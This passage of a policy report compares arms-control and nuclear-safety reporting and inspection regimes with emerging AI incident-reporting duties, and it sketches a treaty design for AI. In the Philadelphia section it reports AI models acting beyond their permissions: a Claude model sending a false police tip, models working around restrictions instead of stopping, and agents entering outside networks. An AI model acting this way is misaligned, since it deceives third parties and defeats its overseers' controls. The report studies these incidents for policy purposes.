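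For AI, A could check a list of B's large data centres much more easily than a statement that nobody in them is training an undeclared model.

Even if other countries would probably notice an omission, a country has little reason to report fully if omissions have no consequences. Countries that file no return under the Biological Weapons Convention seem to suffer little for it. A government that hides a nuclear accident, however, can expect its neighbours to distrust its later assurances about food and radiation, as happened after Chernobyl.

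A country is more likely to report honestly if it benefits from doing so. A government that gives early notice of an accident can ask others for equipment, experts and radiation measurements. In the nuclear safety reviews, it gets advice from countries that have dealt with similar problems. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), preparing a BWC return can also help a government learn which relevant laboratories are on its territory and bring together ministries that rarely discuss them. But these benefits are unlikely to persuade a government to report a weapons programme that it wants to keep.

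### Why a false declaration can still help

Suppose country A's satellites find a large biological laboratory in country B. If B has no duty to declare its laboratories, it can say the site makes vaccines, and A has to prove otherwise. This is difficult because the BWC bans biological agents based on their purpose, and allows them in types and quantities suited to peaceful work. If B has a legal duty to list such laboratories and left this one out, the omission is itself a breach, and A only has to prove that the laboratory exists and belongs on the list.

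A can also share this kind of proof more easily. A commercial satellite photograph may be enough to show that B's list is incomplete, and other governments can compare the photograph with the list themselves. Proof of what happens inside the laboratory, by contrast, might come from a spy whom A needs to protect.

A false statement also commits a government to a story that others can test. Soviet officials said that the victims in Sverdlovsk had eaten bad meat. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian scientists were able to investigate in the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. This pattern fitted an airborne leak far better than contaminated meat. The evidence came 13 years after the outbreak, but it was stronger because the Soviet government had given a specific explanation.

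The BWC returns provide little of this benefit, because leaving out a laboratory does not break the treaty. Omissions can still embarrass a government. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American biological defence projects, including one in which the CIA had tested a copy of a Soviet-designed bomblet. The United States had left these projects out of its returns. It maintained that the work was defensive and lawful, but the secrecy made it look more suspicious.

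Switzerland has suggested turning some of the returns into binding declarations if the parties ever agree on a way to verify the BWC. An omission would then be a breach, and inspectors would have a list to check, as they do in nuclear safeguards.

### The burden on honest countries

A common objection to reporting duties is that honest countries will report accurately while violators lie. The Soviet case largely supports this objection. The Soviet government built a secret weapons industry and submitted misleading forms, and foreign governments learned the truth mainly from defectors. Regular reports could even have done harm by making the Soviet Union look cooperative.

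The burden on honest countries is modest but real. In the Support Unit's poll, a third of the officials said they spent more than two weeks preparing their country's return, and about half needed at least some guidance. Some have no legal power to demand the necessary information from other parts of their government. This is a lot to ask of a small ministry if hardly anyone will read the result. The work would be easier to justify if other governments used the returns, and 77% of the officials saw value in discussing them together.

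The objection is weaker for nuclear safety. Governments usually want their power stations to be safe, so the main danger is that they overlook a weakness. Writing the report may help them notice it, and foreign experts may notice what they have missed. Countries with nuclear power stations also do most of the work, and they have the most to gain from it. A government may still describe an embarrassing weakness too favourably, as Japan's long delay in separating its regulator suggests, but it has less reason to lie than one hiding a weapon.

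## Reporting duties for AI incidents and risks

The strictest reporting duties for AI fall on companies, which have to report to the governments that regulate them. Governments have promised one another much less. As of December 2026, none of the main arrangements requires one government to tell another about a particular AI incident by a fixed deadline.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who reports to whom | Subject | Deadline |
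|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Company to the European Commission | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under a voluntary code |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Company to the state government | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| US task force's incident reporting | No federal statute requires it | Company to the US government | AI incidents | None in statute |
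| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | No | Company to the public, through the OECD | How the company manages risks | Yearly |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, for countries that have joined | Government to other governments | Steps taken to carry out the treaty | Within two years of joining, then periodically |
| US-China incident channel | No published duty | Government to government | Serious AI incidents | None published |
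| Paris Declaration | No | Companies and governments, in any direction | Serious incidents and early signs of danger | None |

### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. They cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses this risk. A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore receives something like a declaration of each such model before any incident occurs.

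If one of these models is involved in a serious incident, the developer must report the incident and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

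The Act sets no deadline in days, but developers can show that they comply with it by following the EU's code of practice, which does. The code gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

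In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

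The federal government depends more on cooperation. The Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, introduced incident reporting that month. But Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier AI, so a developer that failed to report an incident would not be breaking any federal statute written for these models. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines than the American or European rules. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had to report the more serious incidents within one hour.

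Developers that take part in the G7's Hiroshima framework fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes the answers without checking them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Because the questionnaire asks about procedures, a company can describe how it handles incidents without reporting any.

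### The one treaty with a reporting duty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must make sure AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day, but signing alone does not make a country a party. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it.

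Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of governments that have joined the convention, on what it has done to carry out the convention, with the first report due within two years. Even if five countries had ratified the convention on the day it opened, no report would have been due before January 2027, so there is no record yet of whether governments file on time or read each other's reports.

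These reports will resemble those under the Convention on Nuclear Safety more than accident warnings. A government would describe its laws and institutions, but would not have to mention that one of its companies had lost control of a model the previous month. The AI convention also excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. If country B had a secret military model, it could report fully and accurately without mentioning it.

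### The channel between the United States and China

The most important new arrangement between governments is the one the US and China agreed to in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the proposal on 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that China had not yet said whether it accepted.

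China accepted within a week, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. The governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The American statement uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI", because the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence".

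Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let each country alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he meant incidents involving the notifying country's own models. The governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count as serious, or what either side should do after an alert. They have also not published a time limit or a list of facts each alert must contain.

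The channel that Washington and Beijing have announced may not come with a duty to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 so that their leaders could communicate quickly in a crisis, but they did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The announced channel is closer to the hotline than to the 1971 promise.

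Without agreed triggers, an alert could come too late or be misunderstood. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that the two countries don't share criteria for giving notice or an understanding of how to respond. One of them might mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably assume that the US government was behind it.

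It is also unclear which officials would handle such a case. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Trade officials can negotiate an agreement, but someone with technical knowledge has to be on duty at all hours to respond to alerts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. They would need to decide in advance which channel to use if an AI agent turned up in a military network.

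The November meeting in Shenzhen did not visibly settle any of this. Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls this an agreement to establish guardrails, though Trump's words describe a shared opinion more than a commitment. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work.

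Neither BigGo Finance nor AsiaOne reports any progress on the incident channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even an unfinished channel has some value, because officials who have already argued over what counts as an incident will probably find it easier to talk during one. For now, no published rule requires either country to tell the other about an incident.

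### The Paris Declaration

Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. The countries include France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent took part in the discussions even though his government did not sign.

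The declaration covers more kinds of incident than the binding laws do. Its signatories want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other signs that serious harm may be coming. A developer could therefore report that a model had evaded its controls even if no one had been hurt yet, which California's law would rarely require. Companies and governments could share the information among themselves or with each other.

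However, the commitments become weaker as they become more specific. The signatories are "committed" to information sharing and early warning in general, but they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and exchanging reports. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. The commitments don't require anyone to report specific incidents to a designated office by a deadline.

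The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism seems fair when applied to reporting. A signatory that hid a serious incident would violate the spirit of the text, but others would struggle to say which commitment it had broken. The declaration's defenders could reply that companies and governments can start sharing information now, whereas a treaty might take years. This would be a good argument if the signatories published how many reports they had exchanged, because outsiders could then see whether a voluntary system was working.

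The most concrete promise is that governments will offer secure, confidential whistleblowing channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. This could matter more than the language on incident reports, since an employee may speak up when the company would rather stay silent.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

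In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

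The police were more critical, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By Fortune's account, the police received the tip in July and Anthropic told them about it in September or early October. Apparently nothing about the tip had shown that an AI company's model sent it.

Probably none of the binding duties would have required a report. The EU counts an incident as serious only if it leads to serious harm, and a tip that ended up marked as spam caused very little. The EU might have required a report if detectives had acted on the tip and arrested an innocent person. California's law would have required one only if the incident had caused death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Council of Europe's convention and the Hiroshima framework don't deal with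 individual incidents. The US task force had not yet announced its reporting when the tip was sent, and the incident was much too small for a channel meant to prevent crises between the United States and China.

The Paris Declaration best fits the cases Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic reported that in most of them the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the declaration's term "AI control incidents" seems to cover. But Anthropic signed the declaration only in November, and it would not have had to meet a deadline even if it had signed earlier.

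A stricter law would have helped less than it might seem, because Anthropic could not report something it had not noticed. The deadlines in California's law and the EU's code start when the developer learns of an incident. If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident and then has 15 days to report it, the authorities may not hear about it for 75 days. A one-day deadline would reduce that to 61 days, while noticing the incident within five days would reduce it to 20, even with the original deadline.

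A duty to report incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to look for them. A developer that lets agents use the internet could be required to log everything the agents do outside its own systems and review those logs within a few days. This would cost money, and a company with millions of agent runs would have to rely on other AI models for most of the review, which would miss some incidents. Still, a reviewer could search for incidents such as false statements to the police.

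Other countries can detect a serious nuclear accident from its radiation, but the Philadelphia police had the evidence in their own files and had no reason to think it was important. If developers' agents identified themselves whenever they used an outside website, anyone who received a strange message could trace it within hours.

### What a treaty duty would need

A treaty would first have to define an incident. Governments would learn about many dangers too late if the definition covered only actual harm, but they would receive more reports than they could read if it covered every occasion when a model disobeyed an instruction. The OECD separates AI incidents, in which a system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. A treaty could require individual reports on serious incidents and the worst hazards, and only yearly totals for the rest.

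A treaty would also have to decide which models to cover. Many proposals for AI treaties start with the computing power used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A threshold is a sensible way to decide which models a country should declare, but it suits incident reports less well. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was a Haiku model, from the smallest of Anthropic's main lines, and a treaty limited to the very largest models might have excluded it. Applying the reporting duty to all models from any company that develops frontier models would avoid this gap.

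Severity levels would let governments set short deadlines for emergencies without demanding the same speed for everything. The nuclear industry rates events on a scale of seven levels for a similar reason. A simpler version for AI might look like this:

| Level | Example | Developer's first report to its regulator | Notice to other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model gets round a restriction but affects nobody outside the company | Quarterly totals | Yearly totals |
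| 2 | A model acts on an outsider's system and does little harm | 15 days | Only to the country where the system is |
| 3 | A model causes serious harm, or agents break into another organisation's network | 72 hours | 72 hours after that, if the effects may cross a border |
| 4 | A developer loses control of a dangerous model or its weights | 24 hours, even if it only suspects this | Within hours of the developer's report |

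The Philadelphia tip would be at level 2, and an incident in June 2026 probably would be too. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. Under the scale above, the US government would have had to tell Australia. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, which would be at level 3.

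A first report should be short, because in the first hours a developer may know only that something has happened. The developer can report the cause later, as with nuclear accidents. The first report could give the time, the type of model, the systems affected, whether the incident is still going on, and what the recipient can do to protect itself. Developers should also have to tell the people affected, because none of the duties to inform regulators guarantees that someone in the position of the Philadelphia police would hear about the incident.

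Companies will report more if reporting doesn't automatically bring punishment. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA instead of to the FAA, which regulates them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they reported within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI treaty could similarly protect developers who promptly report minor incidents, while still penalising concealment and recklessness.

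Whistleblowers need a way to report that avoids the people they are accusing. An engineer who thinks an employer is hiding an incident can go to the national regulator. But if the government is hiding a model, the engineer would need to reach an international body, and the government might treat that as espionage. The people who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme had to leave the country first. A treaty could forbid retaliation, but a state already breaking the treaty might ignore that ban too.

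Someone has to compare the incident reports, or they may go largely unread, like the returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which an international network of AI institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The same network could analyse incident reports, and governments would find that power far easier to grant.

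The analysts would need to know how much of its agents' activity each developer had reviewed. Suppose country A's developers review a random 60% of their agents' activity and report 12 incidents, while country B's review a random 5% and report two. B's lower total makes its models look safer, but adjusting for the share reviewed suggests about 20 incidents in A (12 ÷ 0.6) and 40 in B (2 ÷ 0.05). Two incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, but the raw totals could still mislead. If governments published only those totals, they would reward developers for reviewing less.

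### Telling a rival about a weakness

A government may worry that an honest report will help its rivals. If country B tells country A that someone has found a way round the safeguards on B's most widely used model, A's intelligence services may try the same method. A report can also reveal a strength. If country B admits that its model accidentally broke into a well-defended network, country A learns that B could probably use the model to break into such networks deliberately.

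Much of this danger comes from technical detail that B can leave out of an early warning. B can say that a model is attacking hospital computers and tell A how to recognise and block it, without explaining how the model escaped its controls. B could explain that after fixing the problem, as security researchers often wait for a repair before they publish a flaw. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested that the United States and China might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder this.

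Some laws already keep such reports confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Such agreements work best between allies, because they would not reassure B much if it expected A's intelligence services to read everything that A's regulator received.

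B may also gain by reporting. If the harm has reached A's territory, A probably knows about the attack already but lacks an explanation for it. If B stays silent, A could retaliate for something that B did not intend.

A would still have to decide whether to believe B, since a government that had attacked deliberately might also call it an accident. B could make its account more credible by shutting down the model at once, giving A the addresses its agents were using, and letting A confirm that the attack had stopped. A deliberate attacker could do all this only by giving up the attack.

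These arguments do not apply to every incident. If something goes wrong with a secret military model inside B and has no effect abroad, B gains almost nothing by telling A and may reveal the programme's existence. A should therefore not expect a report, even if a treaty required one.

### What A would learn from B's reports

Suppose A and B adopt such a treaty, and ten serious incidents happen in B in a year. B's developers notice 60% of them and report 90% of those to B's regulator, and B's government passes on 80% of what it receives. A will learn of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43% of the incidents, or about four of the ten. Better monitoring by the developers would raise this figure the most, because detection is the weakest of the three steps. If B's government instead passed on only the incidents that A was likely to discover anyway, what A learned would depend more on its own detection than on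 the treaty.

The reports that A does receive are useful evidence about B's tests. If B's regulator approved a model as safe and the model then helped criminals break into banks, A would know that the tests had missed something. A could ask which test should have caught the problem and check whether its own tests had the same gap. A can usually believe such reports because a government has little reason to invent embarrassing failures.

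A year in which B reports no incidents is much harder to interpret. B may have had none, its developers may not have been looking, or its government may have withheld the reports. A could narrow down the explanations by requiring B to declare how much activity its developers monitored, and by comparing B's reports with attacks on A's own networks and with whistleblowers' accounts. A would need someone to examine the developers' logs in B to check whether they matched those declarations.

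## Inspection by the other side: the INF and New START treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union declared their nuclear missiles to each other, and each sent its own officers to check the other's declarations. Unilateral inspection like this is the normal method between two states. It accounts for 95% of the bilateral cases in the dataset that *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses.

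### Checking the lists under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections for decades because it feared that the inspectors would be spies, according to The American Conservative. Under the treaty, each country agreed to tell the other where all its banned missiles, launchers and support equipment were, and to let the other's inspectors visit.

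American negotiators first asked for the right to search suspicious sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. In 1987, once the Soviet government seemed willing to accept this demand, the Americans withdrew it because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right in the United States. The final treaty limited inspections to agreed places, including bases in the European countries where the two powers kept the missiles.

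| Type of inspection | What inspectors did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compared the first declarations with what was at the sites | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles | Until mid-1991 |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity | After each site closed |
| Short-notice | Checked current and former missile sites | Up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
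| Factory-gate ("portal") monitoring | Checked what left a missile plant | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

The quotas listed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. Most of the other work came early. The two countries carried out more than 150 baseline inspections in eight weeks, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

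### Watching the factory gates

A list of existing missiles could not show whether a factory was making new ones. Each country therefore let up to 30 of the other's inspectors live near one of its plants and watch the gate around the clock. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987.

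The checks depended mainly on size. At Magna, any vehicle big enough to carry a Pershing II's first stage had to leave by a single road past the Soviet post. The inspectors used a tape measure and a rod to check whether the cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, according to the official history published by the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group. They could also watch the other exits and patrol the two-mile fence, but they could not enter the factory and had no right to search vehicles too small to hold the stage.

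At Votkinsk, the Americans could not rely on measurements alone. The plant still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, and they had to make sure that a container supposedly holding an SS-25 did not hold a banned SS-20. The treaty let them install CargoScan, a machine that took X-ray images of railcars.

CargoScan caused the most serious dispute at either plant. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the images. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched the railcar until 9 March, when Soviet officials removed it and sent out two more without scans. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant agreeing on new procedures,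 and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Americans had opened the first missile's container and measured the other two railcars by hand, so they still had some evidence about what had left. They also knew immediately that the Soviet Union had denied them a treaty right. With only written declarations, they might not have known anything was wrong.

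The treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START I, a treaty on long-range missiles. The INF ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States used its own intelligence to accuse Russia of violating the ban by testing a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States eventually withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The old inspections would probably not have caught the missile, since inspectors could visit only agreed sites and Russia developed it elsewhere.

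### A New START inspection from arrival to report

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total. Inspectors now had to count warheads, which sit under a missile's nose cone. An American inspection of a Russian base for land-based missiles worked as follows.

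The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that its inspection team would arrive at one of two Russian airports, but did not name the base. The team had up to ten members, all from a list of no more than 300 people that Russia had already seen. Russia could object to someone on the list only for a few reasons, such as a criminal conviction. Russian escorts met the team and examined its equipment.

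Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. The base then had an hour to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to hold one. Its staff also had to stop work on the warheads and keep the silo doors shut. Russia had 24 hours to bring the team to the base, and without this freeze it could have used that time to remove extra warheads. Russia also had to say how many of the base's deployed missiles were there. If fewer than half were, the Americans could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection.

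At the base, the escorts handed over a written list of how many warheads were on each missile. The team leader chose one missile for the count only after receiving the list. Russian staff could cover the warheads and other equipment to hide their design, but the covers could not hide the number of warheads. The inspectors could look at the covers first. They then counted the covered warheads and compared the total with the list. They could also look inside a launcher that Russia had declared empty, and check missiles in the maintenance area.

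The Americans could not use their own cameras. If they and their escorts could not resolve a question about an object or building, the Russians had to photograph it at the Americans' request. Both sides signed the final report, in which the Americans could record anything unclear and the Russians could add an explanation. Neither government could publish the findings without the other's consent.

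Each country could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed missiles or bombers. It could make eight more to places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges, or to confirm that the other side had destroyed or converted weapons. Both used all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). They had carried out 328 between them when inspections stopped in 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Their combined quota for the first nine treaty years was 324, so they must have used nearly all of it.

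### How so few visits could be useful

Inspecting ten missiles a year could show the United States whether Russia's warhead figures were reliable, though not how many warheads Russia had. Suppose Russia had put undeclared warheads on a fraction *f* of its missiles, and the Americans checked *n* missiles at random. Their chance of finding at least one false figure would be 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten checks, that chance would be 65% if Russia had cheated on 10% of its missiles, and 89% if it had cheated on 20%. *New START and Verification* (2011), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists making this argument during the debate over the treaty.

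The real odds were somewhat lower, because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases and inspectors could not reach submarines at sea. If seven visits a year went to missiles, the chance of catching false figures on 10% of the missiles would fall to 52%, though Russia would face that risk every year. The method was much weaker against small violations. Nine years of visits, 63 in all, would have only a 47% chance of exposing false figures on 1% of the missiles. American military leaders accepted this because they thought such a small advantage would not matter in a war.

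These calculations depend on the declarations for each missile. Under START I, each type of missile counted as carrying a set number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more. New START required countries to declare the actual number on each missile, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, and each country had to tell the other when one changed status or location. If Russia reported moving a missile to a repair plant and inspectors found the same missile at its base, they would know that the report was false. A missile with an undeclared identifier would also be evidence of a violation.

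The two countries had exchanged 21,727 notifications by early 2021, about 66 for every inspection. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its factory, which partly replaced the permanent American team at Votkinsk. The United States had kept that team there because it feared a secret stockpile of spare missiles. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, later said that this had "proven not to be a genuine worry".

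National technical means, a state's own remote monitoring of others by satellites and signals intelligence, covered much of what inspectors could not. New START banned interference with this monitoring. Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers, and might detect activity at a site Russia had not declared. But they could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone, so the United States needed Russia to declare the number and inspectors to check it.

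The period after inspections stopped gives a rough measure of what they had added. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States had high confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed the limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. National technical means could therefore rule out a large violation, but not a small one. The State Department acknowledged that inspections and declarations would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads.

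### How the inspections ended

The two governments agreed to stop inspections in spring 2020 because of COVID-19. In 2022 the United States tried to restart them, but Russia refused, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. That August, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, using a clause that let a country temporarily exempt a site in exceptional circumstances. It said that Western sanctions and visa rules prevented its inspectors from travelling, so only the Americans would have been able to inspect.

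In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data and notifications. It said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States considered the suspension illegal, but began withholding its own data in March. In June it stopped sending notifications and, as Wasil and colleagues note, revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after almost six years without an inspection.

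Nothing equivalent has replaced New START. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. It said it wanted a better treaty. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

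When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). For now, each country must rely on its own monitoring, and New START's ban on interfering with that monitoring has expired too.

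The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) suggests an agreement based on "cooperative technical means", which would not need inspectors. Countries would use government or commercial satellites to count one another's missile launchers and keep track of bombers. This might be easier to agree on while relations are poor. But satellites could not replace the warhead count, which required someone to look under the nose cone.

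### Free access in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors much more freedom. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959. It limits the use of Antarctica to peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. The original signatories, and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, can each appoint their own citizens as observers. These observers may visit any station at any time, without seeking its operator's consent each time. They can also inspect equipment, and ships or aircraft that are loading or unloading. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in 1964, but the United States could not inspect Soviet missile bases until 1988.

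Governments could accept this because they had little to hide in Antarctica. Their stations did research, and few governments had military plans there they would regret giving up. No country had undisputed territory there either. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, but others rejected those claims, and the treaty left the question open. Requiring the landowner's consent for inspections would have forced the parties to agree first on who owned the land.

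Even there, access is harder in practice than on paper. Inspectors need ships or aircraft and good weather, so they usually go in summer and visit only a few stations. They now spend much of their time on environmental matters such as waste and fuel storage. The system has worked well for decades, but inspectors have never had to find a weapon that a government badly wanted to keep.

### What made inspection between rivals possible

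Both sides had the same rights at Votkinsk and Magna, though they did not learn the same amount. The Soviet inspectors were guarding against renewed production at a plant that had stopped making the banned motors, while the Americans were watching one that still made similar missiles. The equal rights mattered politically because neither government had to accept anything the other refused. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that in the first weeks, officials at both plants discussed whether the two teams were receiving equal treatment in everyday life. Russia's complaint about visas and flights in 2022 may have been partly a pretext, but it was effective because inspection had always depended on reciprocity.

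Each country also needed its own skilled people. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 and trained 20 teams for the first inspections. The two officers who took turns leading the Votkinsk team spoke fluent Russian and had served at the embassy in Moscow. A contractor supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans there, including engineers, technicians and linguists. They lived on about two and a half acres and had to request permission to leave a day ahead. A country without enough experts willing to do such work could have the same inspection rights but learn much less. This would also matter if the United States and China ever inspected each other's AI developers.

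The inspected side had to be able to protect its secrets. At missile bases, it relied on escorts, covers and the ban on inspectors' cameras. At Magna, all plant employees had security training before the Soviet team arrived. Inspections could still be useful because the inspectors needed only a few simple facts, such as the length of a motor or the number of warheads, which they could get without learning how the weapons worked.

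The governments also needed to be able to settle disputes. CargoScan started running only after a protest between foreign ministers and a visit by experts. New START's joint commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year, but it could not work once Russia refused to attend. The two countries did not need friendly relations, however, and kept inspecting each other for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

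The two sides needed even less trust in each other's honesty. George Connell, one of the American commanders at Votkinsk, said he was "paid to be skeptical" and that it was up to the Soviets to prove their innocence. The system was designed for the possibility that either side might cheat. Each side only had to trust the other to let its inspectors in and let them leave safely.

### The limits of inspecting each other

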